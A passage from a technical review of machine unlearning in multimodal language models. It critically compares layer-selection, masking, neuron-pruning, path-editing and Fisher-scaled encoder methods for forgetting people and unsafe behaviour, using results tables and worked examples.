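| MLP layers, random | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Attention, around its tracing peak | 74.0 | 76.5 |

Only updates to the highest-ranked MLP layers produced real forgetting with good retention. Updates to attention removed almost nothing, although attention had its own strong peak in the trace. This is consistent with the idea that the MLPs supply the answer and attention gathers it.

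Where knowledge is stored cannot fully explain the collapse in the fourth and fifth rows. A random set should contain some high-ranked, some middle and some low-ranked layers, so its result should fall somewhere between theirs, yet it was worse than all of them. One possible cause is that random sets can include layers 0 and 1, which PAVA always excludes and whose output feeds every later layer. Another is the learning rate, since the table gives each choice at one setting, and Chew and colleagues showed that a ranking of forgetting losses at one learning rate can reverse at another. Ko and colleagues also cite earlier work on text models which found that tracing scores need not predict the best layer to edit. Their ablation is good evidence that the selected layers tolerate NPO well, but weaker evidence that other layers could not do so with gentler training.

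The number of layers matters less. With the full method, correctness on forgotten people was 62% with three selected layers, 36% with seven or nine, and 44% with fourteen. Raising λ from 1 to 3 increased correctness on retained people from 69.2% to 74.9%, while only one more question about forgotten people was answered correctly.

### Forgetting by name and then by face

If names and faces depend on different layers, a provider that wants to delete the facts entirely has to edit both. Ko and colleagues tested this on LLaVA with part of MLLMU-Bench. They first unlearned text-only questions, either in the whole backbone or only in the MLP layers that tracing picked out for names. They matched the two versions on fill-in-the-blank scores for forgotten and retained people, but these scores did not reflect some of the damage from editing the whole backbone. In that version, 88% of text-only answers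 about retained people were still of the right kind, compared with 100% in the restricted version.

They then did a second round of unlearning, on image questions. Another whole-backbone update reduced correctness on forgotten people just from 72% to 64%, while updating only the layers for faces reduced it to 38%. Text-only correctness on retained people fell from 36% before any unlearning to 18% after the two whole-backbone updates and to 34% after the two restricted ones. Correctness on image questions about retained people fell from 69% at the start to 59% with the anchor and 49% without it.

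The results support the separation of the two pathways, with some reservations. The second stage did not compare the methods at equal forgetting, because the whole-backbone version forgot far less. The model's text-only correctness was 36% at the start, which suggests that it had learned the facts poorly in that form. Ko and colleagues do not report text-only scores for the forgotten people after the second stage, so it is unclear whether the earlier deletion lasted.

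### When a picture brings the answer back

PAVA trains on questions about images. Unlearning in the backbone with text alone takes less compute because the encoder doesn't have to run. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* that this would be enough for safety, since every input ends up in the language model's space. Liu, Duan and colleagues (2026) found cases where it fails in *Stochastic Meta-Unlearning*. They trained models to classify memes, then unlearned a group of memes in the backbone using only their text. Accuracy on those memes fell when the question contained only the text, but often recovered when the full model also received the picture.

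Their method updates only the backbone but uses the full model to evaluate the update. Let θ₀ be the backbone's trainable weights. Each training round has an inner and an outer loop.

1. The inner loop takes four unlearning steps on text examples, each of the form θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − α∇L_text(θₖ).
2. The updated backbone, with weights θ₄, goes back between the frozen encoder and projector.
3. The full model answers questions with pictures, and an outer loss rewards forgetting the target memes and preserving the others.
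4. The gradient of the outer loss passes back through the four inner steps and updates θ₀, the weights from which the inner loop began:

θ₀ ← θ₀ − β d/dθ₀ [L_forget(θ₄) + L_retain(θ₄)]

A few text-only unlearning steps from the resulting weights should produce forgetting that also holds for pictures. The method is "stochastic" because each round can draw a different target, forgetting loss and question format, so that the weights suit more than one deletion request.

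Liu, Duan and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B with two meme collections. The baselines also updated only the backbone, but computed their loss through the full model at every step. The table shows percent accuracy on questions that include the picture, for forgotten / retained memes.

| Method | Hateful Memes, Qwen | Hateful Memes, InternVL | Covid Memes, Qwen | Covid Memes, InternVL |
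|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic Meta-Unlearning | 20.8 / 72.3 | 18.2 / 83.4 | 2.6 / 81.0 | 8.4 / 69.4 |
| Gradient difference | 0.9 / 31.2 | 64.1 / 60.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 8.6 / 23.0 |
| NPO | 64.2 / 52.1 | 73.3 / 67.7 | 7.1 / 34.1 | 8.9 / 23.3 |
| RMU | 70.1 / 65.1 | 77.1 / 74.5 | 2.6 / 20.0 | 10.0 / 27.9 |

The new method separates forgotten from retained memes far better than the baselines do, but adding the picture still recovers some of the forgotten information. On Hateful Memes, accuracy on the forgotten group rose from 9.8% with text alone to 20.8% with the picture for Qwen, and from 5.8% to 18.2% for InternVL.

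These scores are a strange measure of forgetting. Hateful Memes has only two labels, so guessing gives about 50%, and a score of 20% means that the model usually gives the wrong label or an unusable reply. A model that had never trained on the forgotten memes would probably classify them about as well as other unseen memes, and the fine-tuned model got about 81% of those right. The experiment shows that feedback from the full model can control the answers to image questions, but not that the model returned to the state it would have had without the data.

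The training schedule may also explain part of the method's lead. The inner step size α is 0.00001, and passing the gradient back through one inner step multiplies it by roughly 1 − α × curvature. Unless the loss is very sharply curved, this factor is close to 1, so the outer update is nearly an ordinary unlearning step through the full model. The method trains for five epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001, while the baselines train for one epoch at 0.00005. Training a baseline on the same schedule would show how much the inner loop adds.

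The tests with a new target are more informative because the outer loop has not trained against that target. Liu, Duan and colleagues report that forgetting usually carried over to the new target, except that Qwen's accuracy there rose in Covid Memes when the question included a picture. The weights also worked when the final text-only steps used NPO or RMU instead of the gradient difference loss from the outer training.

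Liu, Duan and colleagues argue in an appendix that the image side is an unreliable place to unlearn. But for Hateful Memes, the Qwen scores in the appendix table are identical to those in the main results for baselines in the backbone, so they are not evidence about the encoder. The paper's authors acknowledge that freezing the encoder and projector may limit forgetting when those parts hold the target information.

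Balaji and colleagues found the opposite for harmful requests. Unlearning on text in the backbone carried over strongly to images in all three of their models. The results probably differ because the targets do. A harmful request means much the same thing whether it is typed or shown as an image of text, but a meme's label often depends on the picture and caption together, so the picture gives the model information that text-only training never covered.

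### Forget examples in words or in pictures

The form of the forget examples also affects which parts of the model an update can change, since text examples can change only the backbone. In *Words Before Pixels*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three forms. Their main forget set comes from VLGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe questions about images. They wrote each example in three ways: the original image and question, a one-sentence caption with the question, and the image alone with a generic prompt. They then unlearned with NPO and a retain term. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with 341 forget examples of each form.

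| Forget examples | Unsafe requests refused or answered irrelevantly (%) | Safe questions refused or answered irrelevantly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.7 | 10.6 |
| Image and question | 32.6 | 19.0 |
| Image alone | 35.5 | 21.5 |
| Caption and question | 47.6 | 23.5 |

Captions removed the unsafe behaviour most effectively but reduced performance on safe questions somewhat more. Only captions and the original pairs can be compared fairly, because both train against the same unsafe answers. The image-only examples use a three-sentence description of the picture as the answer, so they teach the model to forget a description rather than a harmful reply. Their weak result therefore doesn't show that images work poorly for unlearning.

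Mixing caption examples with original pairs worked better still. After training on 1,000 caption examples alone, the model refused or gave an irrelevant reply to 58.8% of unsafe requests. Adding 500 original pairs raised this to 97.5%, but the model also refused or replied irrelevantly to more safe questions, 35.1% compared with 26.0%. Yao and colleagues attribute the gain to the pairs, which keep the training tied to real pictures, but the mixed run also had 50% more examples.

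Their method, ModRoute, chooses the form for each example. It computes the average absolute gradient of the loss with respect to the image's pixel values, converts the examples with the largest averages to their captions, and keeps the rest as pairs. It applies the same rule to the retain set, and repeats the calculation during training because the gradients change. When ModRoute converted half of the examples, LLaVA refused or gave an irrelevant reply to 97.6% of unsafe requests and 30.5% of safe ones.

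Yao and colleagues combine the results into one score, with 60% of the weight on unsafe requests and the rest on the quality of answers to safe ones. With half of the examples converted, ModRoute averaged 0.814 over five seeds on LLaVA, compared with 0.563 for random selection. On InternVL3-8B, the averages were 0.901 and 0.787. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients also did worse than ModRoute, in a single run. ModRoute's advantage over random selection was not statistically significant when the methods converted three-quarters of the examples, since most random selections then contain many of the same ones. Because the score gives unsafe requests more weight, a model that mishandles nearly a third of safe questions can still score well.

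The finding applies best to behaviour that words can describe. Yao and colleagues note that identities, object categories and artistic styles may need image examples. A caption such as "a man with grey hair in a blue shirt" fits many people, so unlearning on it does not specify which face to forget. Unlearning on a caption with the person's name would teach the model to forget the facts by name, which is the other goal of unlearning and, on Ko and colleagues' evidence, depends on other layers.

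### Models without a separate vision encoder

Some recent models have no vision encoder. They pass patches of pixels through a small projection straight into the backbone, which must learn to process images itself. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, name Gemma 4 12B Unified and Inkling as examples. In their own encoder-free models, the early backbone layers transformed image tokens much more than the same layers did in models with an encoder, acting as an implicit encoder. These backbones also contain many alternative subnetworks, called experts, and image tokens concentrated on some of them. Other designs give vision its own weights inside the backbone. Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, describe Mono-InternVL as a single transformer with separate weights for images and text. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026),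 in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, found that vision-only modules in the early layers of a backbone performed about as well as an encoder in front of it.

The implications for unlearning in models without a separate encoder are inferred, since the usual test models, such as LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, all have one. The choice would be between layers, experts and sets of weights within one network, rather than between encoder, projector and backbone. If image tokens have their own weights, editing those weights could not change the answer to a text-only question, just as with an encoder. If all tokens share the same weights, the early layers, which LLaVA uses for names, would also have to process pixels, so editing them would risk more damage to perception. Researchers would have to measure Fisher overlap again in such a model before relying on its MLP layers as a safe place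 to edit.

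## Selecting individual parameters across components

Ko and colleagues picked layers with a causal trace and kept every other weight frozen. Other methods work at a finer grain. They score each weight, neuron or layer using the data to forget, usually compared with the data to keep, and change only the highest-scoring parts anywhere in the model, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose between encoder, projector and backbone in advance. These methods clearly beat ordinary unlearning in their own papers, but groups that later ran two of them, MMUnlearner and MANU, often found less forgetting or more damage.

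### MMUnlearner's mask

The loss in *MMUnlearner* is gradient difference with one addition, a mask m:

L = −m ⊙ L(forget) + L(retain)

The mask holds a 0 or a 1 for every weight, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The forgetting term does not change weights whose mask value is 0, but ordinary training on the retain set can still change every weight.

To fill in the mask, Huo and colleagues take the gradient of the ordinary loss on two collections of data, before any unlearning, and compare the squares:

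m = 1 if (gradient on target data)² ÷ (gradient on protected data)² ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise

The target data are image questions about the people to forget. The protected data are text-only questions about those people, plus both image and text-only questions about retained people. The published formula attaches the retained portraits to the text-only questions, which looks like a slip. The threshold is 1 in all the experiments.

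Take four weights with these gradients:

| Weight | Gradient, target data | Gradient, protected data | Ratio of squares | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.40 | 0.10 | 16 | 1 |
| w₂ | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0 |
| w₃ | 0.02 | 0.01 | 4 | 1 |
| w₄ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |

One small step of gradient ascent at learning rate η raises the loss on the target data by about η times the sum of the squared target gradients, which is 0.29η if all four weights move and 0.20η with the mask. The same step raises the loss on the protected data by η times the sum of the products of the two gradients, which is 0.26η without the mask and 0.08η with it. The mask therefore keeps about 70% of the forgetting and avoids about 70% of the damage. All of the reduction in damage comes from freezing w₂, the second most useful weight for forgetting and the most important one for the protected data. The mask also selects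 w₃, which has a ratio of 4, although that weight hardly matters to either collection.

Huo and colleagues call the method "geometry-constrained", where the geometry is the shape of the loss around the starting model. The squared gradients approximate the diagonal Fisher information, and the constraint stops the forgetting term from changing weights where the protected loss is steeper than the target loss. The constraint applies to each weight separately and does not limit how much a permitted weight can change.

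The published approximation squares the gradient of the loss on the whole collection, whereas Fisher information averages the squared gradients of single examples, so in the approximation gradients from different examples can cancel. If two protected examples have gradients of +1 and −1 on some weight, the gradient of their average loss is 0 and the weight gets no protection, even though both examples depend on it.

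### What the mask added in the original experiments

Gradient difference is the natural control because it uses the same loss without the mask. The table gives percent correct, except for text-only questions on CLEAR, which are scored with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the true answer that runs from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark and model | Method | Forgotten, image | Forgotten, text | Retained, image | Retained, text |
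|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLLMU-Bench, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Starting model | 45.8 | 38.4 | 45.2 | 37.5 |
| | Gradient difference | 40.0 | 33.6 | 44.3 | 31.5 |
| | With the mask | 31.2 | 34.2 | 44.2 | 35.1 |
| MLLMU-Bench, Qwen2-VL-7B | Starting model | 55.2 | 55.0 | 56.0 | 58.6 |
| | Gradient difference | 54.4 | 52.8 | 38.8 | 54.4 |
| | With the mask | 44.0 | 54.4 | 56.0 | 55.7 |
| CLEAR, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Starting model | 63.3 | 0.367 | 54.0 | 0.352 |
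| | Gradient difference | 47.3 | 0.197 | 43.4 | 0.220 |
| | With the mask | 36.2 | 0.348 | 46.6 | 0.338 |
| CLEAR, Qwen2-VL-7B | Starting model | 67.0 | 0.116 | 70.9 | 0.098 |
| | Gradient difference | 63.3 | 0.125 | 71.4 | 0.088 |
| | With the mask | 50.0 | 0.123 | 70.9 | 0.100 |

In all four settings the mask brought more forgetting on image questions. The clearest evidence that it protects biographies comes from LLaVA on CLEAR, where text-only answers about the forgotten authors kept nearly their original score, while gradient difference cut it almost in half. The Qwen2-VL results on CLEAR can't show this because the model's text-only score was 0.116 before unlearning, which left little knowledge to protect. Accuracy on real celebrities in MLLMU-Bench fell by only 0.7 points on LLaVA and 2.0 on Qwen2-VL.

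One example in the paper is Anika Graves, an invented architect. After masked unlearning, the model called her a marine biologist when given her portrait, but still gave her correct birth year when the question used her name. With each of the four baselines, the model named her profession correctly from the portrait but got her birth year wrong.

The baselines may have been weaker than necessary. Huo and colleagues trained every method for two epochs with the same learning rate and batch size, the kind of set-up that Chew and colleagues criticised. Gradient ascent and NPO changed LLaVA's image accuracy on MLLMU-Bench by less than three points, and a higher learning rate might have changed it more.

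As the share of people to forget grew from 5% to 15%, retained accuracy fell for every method, but text-only accuracy under the mask rose. Huo and colleagues attribute the rise to the protected data, which gains text-only questions about each additional person to forget.

The chosen weights cluster in the middle layers, in both the MLP and the attention modules. Gradient ascent and NPO also change the middle layers most, but they heavily alter the shallow attention layers too, which earlier interpretability studies link to the transfer of visual information. The concentration in the middle layers roughly matches the bands Ko and colleagues found by tracing. Excluding the encoder from the update made little difference to forgetting.

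### MANU and the neurons that separate pictures from text

In this literature, a neuron is one unit in the hidden layer of an MLP module, and its activation is the number it produces for an input. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2025), from the team behind MLLMU-Bench, proposes MANU, a method that removes neurons. MANU scores every neuron in the MLP layers of the encoder and the backbone. It needs no training, only runs of the model on the forget and retain sets, each split into image questions and text-only questions.

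For one data set, a neuron gets four scores:

1. Absolute importance is |a − b| ÷ (a + b), where a and b are its average absolute activations on image questions and on text-only questions.
2. Frequency importance has the same form, with the number of examples on which the activation exceeds a threshold in place of the average.
3. Variance importance grows with the spread of its activations within each kind of question.
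4. Root-mean-square importance is the square root of the same kind of ratio, computed from summed squares of the activations.

The four add up to an importance I, and the pruning score is

S = I(forget set) ÷ I(retain set)

MANU sets the weights of the neurons in the top α% to zero.

Three of the four scores measure how differently a neuron responds to pictures and to text, which is an odd criterion when the goal is to remove a fact from both. A backbone neuron that averages 2.0 on image questions about a forgotten person and 2.0 on text-only questions has an absolute importance of 0, while one that averages 0.03 and 0.01 gets 0.5. Unless the text-only runs include a blank image, they never reach the encoder, so for any active encoder neuron b is 0 and all three ratios equal 1 on both data sets. Only the variance can then distinguish one encoder neuron from another.

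When MANU pruned 2% of LLaVA's neurons to make it forget 5% of the invented people, accuracy on those people fell from 51.7% to 41.3%, averaged over image and text-only questions. Accuracy on the retained people fell from 46.1% to 43.4%. On Idefics2-8B, accuracy fell from 53.8% to 37.1% on the forgotten people and from 46.1% to 42.7% on the retained ones. Liu and colleagues also chart the two kinds of question separately. Gradient ascent and gradient difference caused more forgetting on image questions than on text-only ones, while MANU's losses were more even.

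However, LLaVA and Idefics2 have identical retained scores, to two decimals, for the starting model, gradient ascent and KL minimisation. Their scores on the reworded test set also match. Two different models are unlikely to produce such similar results, so one table probably contains copied numbers.

The selection quickly runs out of good candidates as more neurons are pruned. With 10% of people to forget, removing 2% of LLaVA's neurons lowered scores by 10.8 points on the forgotten people and 1.8 on the retained ones. Removing 10% instead of 2% lowered scores by another 3.6 points on the forgotten people and 10.7 on the retained ones, which left both groups at about 34%.

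### MIP-Editor and paths through the layers

Scoring neurons one at a time ignores that a neuron in layer 12 depends on the outputs of layers 1 to 11. *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* argues that this is why forgetting differs between images and text, and why pruning damages reasoning that retained answers need. The paper's method, MIP-Editor, scores paths, which are sets of neurons drawn from every MLP layer, and looks for one path in the backbone and another in the encoder.

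To compute the backbone score, the method scales the activations of all neurons on the path from zero up to their normal values in m equal steps. At each step, it measures how steeply the probability of the right answer rises with each of those activations. It then adds up the slopes and weights them by the normal activations. For the encoder, the method uses the log-probability and squares the slopes, as in Fisher information. A greedy search builds each path by taking the best neuron in the first layer, adding the second-layer neuron that gives the highest joint score with it, and continuing to the last layer.

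To test this, the researchers kept only the k highest-ranked neurons in every layer of Qwen2.5-VL-3B and switched off the rest. With neurons chosen from paths, the quality of generated answers began to recover once k passed 32 and peaked around 512. With neurons ranked individually, quality approached that level only near 8,192. Paths seem to find neurons that the model needs, but the test doesn't show that those neurons are specific to the forgotten people, and the search makes no comparison with retained data.

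The edit first sets the path neurons to zero. It then unfreezes those neurons alone and trains them with ordinary loss on the retain set and a version of RMU. For an input x about a forgotten person, RMU sets a target

v = λ‖h(x)‖u

where h(x) is the original hidden state at a chosen layer, u is a random direction and λ is a constant. Training pulls the hidden state towards v and holds the hidden states of retained inputs close to their original values.

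The table shows percent correct on MLLMU-Bench for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with 5% of people to forget.

| Version | Forgotten, image | Retained, image | Forgotten, text | Retained, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.2 | 37.7 | 49.6 | 47.2 |
| Full method | 4.8 | 58.2 | 9.3 | 36.3 |
| Backbone path only | 36.0 | 31.6 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Encoder path only | 32.0 | 33.5 | 49.6 | 47.6 |
| Both paths, without the RMU step | 43.6 | 46.0 | 42.8 | 52.1 |
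| Neurons scored one at a time | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| RMU on the whole model | 8.0 | 14.7 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

The last two rows support using paths, because both alternatives wrecked the model. The full method's results are strange, though. Its score of 4.8% is six right answers out of 125, and guessing would give about 31, so the model is avoiding the correct option. Accuracy on portraits of retained people rose 20 points above the starting model's, so the retain-set training improved on what the starting model had learned about those people.

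The text-only results are also inconsistent. Editing the encoder path alone left the text-only score for forgotten people at 49.6%, as expected of an encoder edit. Adding that path to the backbone path should therefore leave the score near 41.6%, but the full method reached 9.3%. The runs probably differ in more than the choice of path. The effects on LLaVA were smaller and more plausible. Accuracy on image questions fell from 56.8% to 38.4% for forgotten people and from 51.6% to 47.2% for retained people.

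### Choosing layers, vectors or attention values

Some methods score larger units than neurons. SLUG, by Cai, Tan and Asif, updates a single high-impact layer with a single-layer gradient. *RAZOR* extends the idea to a handful of layers. Its score for layer l is

φ(l) = ‖g_f‖² ÷ ‖θ‖² × (1 − cos(g_f, g_r))^α

where θ holds the layer's weights and g_f and g_r are the gradients of its forgetting and retaining losses. The first factor is large when the forgetting gradient is large for the size of the layer. The second falls to zero when the two gradients point the same way, because raising the forgetting loss would then raise the retaining loss too. RAZOR updates the layers above a threshold, finds a step size for each by binary search on validation data, and adds further layers until the model meets its targets, usually within six.

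On LLaVA-1.6, both methods removed the recognition of ten celebrities, one at a time. Accuracy on the forgotten celebrity averaged 1.9% for RAZOR and 2.6% for SLUG, and scores on the general test MMBench averaged 60.4% and 59.8%. On both measures, results varied more between celebrities than between the two methods' averages, and SLUG was better at removing Robert Downey Jr. Editing one layer, as SLUG does, is evidently almost enough to break the recognition of a famous face that the model already knew before the experiment. RAZOR's edits for LLaVA are in the vision encoder, mostly beyond its eighth layer, so the facts about these celebrities in the backbone remain.

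Knowledge Vector Weakening (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, January 2026) treats the output of an MLP module as a sum of stored vectors. It compares how the model uses those vectors on the forget and retain sets, then weakens the ones tied to the forget set, without training. Ko and colleagues classify it as a method that needs a retain set.

*SIEVE* (Goh, Cap and colleagues, October 2026) chooses a kind of activation rather than ranking parameters. An attention head computes O = PV, where P sets how much each token contributes and V holds the content it contributes, called its value. The method pushes the values towards zero on forget examples and keeps them close to those of a frozen copy of the model on retain examples. The objective also includes ordinary losses on the answers, with the sign reversed for forget examples.

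Their task is also harder than forgetting a whole person. The model has to forget someone's profession, for example, and still name that person's hobby from the same photograph. On LLaVA, accuracy on the image questions to be forgotten fell from 69.7% to 20.1%, while accuracy on retained questions fell from 43.8% to 39.2%. Without the term that preserves retained values, retained accuracy dropped to 18.5%, so most of the protection comes from that term. The forgetting generalized poorly to altered portraits with reworded questions, where accuracy fell only from 50.2% to 44.4%. It generalized much better with text-only questions, where the corresponding score fell from 43.4% to 25.5%.

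### What other groups found

Several of these papers rerun MMUnlearner and MANU as baselines, and the next table compares these runs with the original results. The forget set is 5% of people in every row except those of Goh and colleagues, who divide the data by question. Scores are percentages on MLLMU-Bench image questions before and after unlearning, except that MANU's own scores average image and text-only questions. Ko and colleagues report the percentage of open-ended answers that GPT-4o mini judged correct, while the other scores are for multiple-choice questions.

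| Method | Run by | Model | Forgotten | Retained | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMUnlearner | *MMUnlearner* | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.8 → 31.2 | 45.2 → 44.2 | 47.4 → 46.7 |
| | | Qwen2-VL-7B | 55.2 → 44.0 | 56.0 → 56.0 | 77.3 → 75.3 |
| | *AIM* | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 39.2 → 29.6 | 39.0 → 38.5 | 52.4 → 44.6 |
| | | Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.0 → 48.0 | 69.0 → 60.0 | 74.4 → 58.0 |
| | Goh and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 69.7 → 36.6 | 43.8 → 37.2 | 46.2 → 32.8 |
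| | | Qwen2-VL-7B | 52.8 → 37.4 | 62.2 → 46.5 | 63.1 → 52.3 |
| MANU | Liu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.7 → 41.3 | 46.1 → 43.4 | 51.8 → 49.6 |
| | MIP-Editor paper | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 56.8 → 56.0 | 51.6 → 52.1 | – |
| | | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.2 → 36.0 | 37.7 → 34.5 | – |
| | *AIM* | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 39.2 → 40.8 | 39.0 → 43.8 | 52.4 → 53.5 |
| | | Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.0 → 49.6 | 69.0 → 61.9 | 74.4 → 68.9 |
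| | Ko and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72.0 → 50.0 | 71.1 → 62.9 | – |
| | | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.0 → 46.0 | 83.4 → 45.7 | – |

MMUnlearner also removes the targeted knowledge when other groups run it, but it damages more of the model's other knowledge. Accuracy on celebrities fell by at most two points in the original paper and by 8 to 16 points in the four reruns. This gap is consistent across two groups and three models, and it is too large to be noise.

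MANU's results vary more. Two groups found that it made LLaVA forget almost nothing, as measured by multiple-choice questions. Ko and colleagues found that it made Qwen2.5-VL-7B forget a lot, but the model lost just as much about the people it was supposed to remember, scoring 46.0% on the people to forget and 45.7% on everyone else. Its answers about the forgotten people were all still relevant, so it was not producing gibberish.

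The results differ again on ReMem, where the starting model had thoroughly learned 20 invented people. When *AIM* tested the removal of one person, exact recall of that person's details fell from 93% to 20% under MANU and to 23% under MMUnlearner, while recall for the others stayed above 96% with both. With two people to forget, MANU's results were similar, but MMUnlearner cut recall to zero for the forgotten pair and from 100% to 22% for the other 18.

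These reruns are not neutral, because each comes from a paper with a competing method, and the competitors probably spent more effort tuning their own. The paper by Ko and colleagues and *AIM* come from the same laboratory, and both report single runs. Three groups measured both forgetting and the loss of other knowledge, but none of them ran MIP-Editor, so there are no comparable results for it. Still, a method is a risky choice for a real deletion request if its side effects grow from two points to 16 when someone else runs it.

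### Why the selection is fragile

MMUnlearner's protected data include no real-world photographs, as Huo and colleagues noted for the encoder, and no questions about the hair or clothes in a forgotten person's portrait. Whether the model keeps its knowledge of celebrities therefore depends on how much the weights storing that knowledge overlap with those for the retained people, and this overlap can differ between two starting models that learned the same profiles.

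The threshold of 1 also has no fixed meaning. If the protected gradients shrink by half everywhere, every ratio grows fourfold and many more weights pass. Gradients shrink as a model learns its data better, so the number of weights selected depends on how the starting model was trained. Huo and colleagues observed a larger share of selected weights in Qwen2-VL than in LLaVA, and suggested that Qwen2-VL's features are more robust. For weights like w₃ above, where both gradients are close to zero, the ratio is mostly noise, and a forget set of 25 people gives a noisy estimate for billions of weights.

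Scores also go out of date as the model changes. MMUnlearner computes its mask once, at the starting model, and then trains for two epochs. *AIM* measured how much squared gradients in the encoder change during its own unlearning, which deliberately keeps each step small. On ReMem, the cosine similarity between the squared gradients before and after unlearning was 0.67 to 0.79 for the retained people and 0.61 to 0.66 for the forgotten ones. After a larger update, a mask computed at the start is probably a poor guide to which parameters matter at the end.

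Pruning avoids that problem because it happens in one step, but setting a neuron to zero removes everything it contributes, including to the model's handling of retained people and ordinary photographs. MANU's steep losses as pruning increases from 2% to 10% of neurons suggest that few neurons mainly encode information about the people to forget.

A final difficulty is that methods that score each weight separately miss cases where two faces use the same weights in different combinations. Suppose an output is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a forgotten face gives the inputs (1, 1) while a retained face gives (1, −1). Each weight's gradient has the same size on both faces, apart from how wrong the model's answer is in each case. If the error is slightly larger on the retained face, the ratio of forget to retain gradient size falls below 1 for both weights, and the mask freezes them. Yet adding 0.1 to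 both weights would change the output by 0.2 for the forgotten face and leave it unchanged for the retained one.

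## Limiting the direction of the update to protect shared representations

One way to separate the two faces in that example is to let every weight in a component change but restrict the update mainly to directions that retained knowledge hardly depends on. SineProject, by Garg and colleagues, instead caps the size of each weight's change, regardless of the update's direction.

### Three ways to move two weights

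Suppose a component has two weights and the forget gradient is (1, 1), so moving either weight brings the same amount of forgetting. The retained data depend on the weights very unequally, with Fisher values of 100 and 1. If a step moves the weights by a and b, then to a first approximation

forgetting = a + b

drift on retained data = 100a² + b²

A plain gradient step moves both weights equally. A mask freezes the first weight. A Fisher-scaled step divides each gradient by its Fisher value.

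| Step | Movement (a, b) | Forgetting | Drift | Forgetting if the drift is held to 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (1, 1) | 2 | 101 | 0.20 |
| Masked | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Fisher-scaled | (0.01, 1) | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The scaled step loses about half of the forgetting but avoids 99% of the drift. The mask does almost as well in this example because the two Fisher values are far apart. If they were 2 and 1, *MMUnlearner*'s rule would still freeze the first weight, because its forget gradient is smaller than its retain gradient, and the masked step would give a forgetting of 1 for a drift of 1. A scaled step in the direction (0.5, 1) would give a forgetting of 1.22 for the same drift. The survey *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (2026) describes selective updates as a gradient multiplied entry by entry by a mask. The scaled step has the same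 form, but its multipliers can take any positive value.

Using one Fisher value per weight ignores how weights act together. In the example of the two faces, the retained face gives the inputs (1, −1), so changing the weights by a and b causes a true drift of (a − b)², which is zero when both change by 1. The separate Fisher values predict a drift of a² + b², or 2. If the retained face gave (1, 1) instead, the true drift would be 4, but the prediction would still be 2. Predicting the drift correctly requires the full Fisher matrix, which records how pairs of weights act together, but a vision encoder with 300 million weights has far too many pairs to store.

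### AIM: a Fisher-scaled update of the encoder

*AIM* applies the scaled step to the vision encoder. It is designed for a provider that no longer has any retained images, or the original questions and answers, when a deletion request arrives. The provider does have photographs of the person to forget and a list of attribute types, such as name and occupation.

The method relies on identity and appearance questions occupying separate regions of the backbone's last-layer activations. Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B on MLLMU-Bench raised the cosine similarity between the main axis of variation in these activations and the line between the two groups from 0.65 to 0.985. The activations cluster by person only late in the network. On a scale where 1 means the clusters match the people exactly, the score was 0.29 at layer 12, 0.48 at layer 24 and 0.94 at layer 32. These clusters largely disappeared when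 the researchers showed the same model ReMem portraits it had never trained on.

All of this concerns the end of the backbone, but AIM edits the encoder, so the researchers also ran a test on the image side. They trained a pixel perturbation on four identity questions until the model answered that it could not identify the person. On 11 other identity questions about the same images, LLaVA then refused 100% of the time and Qwen3-VL-8B 85%. On ten questions about appearance, LLaVA refused 10% of the time and Qwen never refused, but only 63% of LLaVA's answers kept their meaning, compared with 85% of Qwen's. The effect was selective, but the perturbation, which had no size limit, also damaged LLaVA's perception.

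AIM limits the size of the update and works in two stages. The first stage leaves the model unchanged and learns one perturbation, T, which it adds to every photograph of the people to forget. The loss rewards refusals to eight kinds of identity question, penalises the size of T, and rewards T for shifting the encoder's output in the same direction for every photograph. Without this last term, the updates from different photographs would tend to cancel. The second stage trains the encoder to give the same output for each plain photograph as the original encoder gave for that photograph with T added.

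The Fisher scaling enters in the second stage. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the encoder's output for one retained image with respect to the weights. A small change Δθ in the weights shifts that output by about JΔθ, and the squared length of the shift is ΔθᵀJᵀJΔθ. Averaging JᵀJ over each person's photographs and adding up the retained people gives a matrix F_retain. The best step is the one that lowers the forgetting loss the most while the total drift stays within a budget ε:

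minimise g_fᵀΔθ, subject to ΔθᵀF_retainΔθ ≤ ε

where g_f is the gradient of the forgetting loss. Introducing a multiplier λ for the constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives g_f + 2λF_retainΔθ = 0, and so

Δθ = −η F_retain⁻¹ g_f, with η = 1/(2λ)

With F_retain holding 100 and 1 on its diagonal, this is the scaled step in the table above, apart from its sign. F_retain is a sum over people, so it equals the sum over everyone minus the part for the people to forget:

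Δθ = −η (F_full − F_f)⁻¹ g_f

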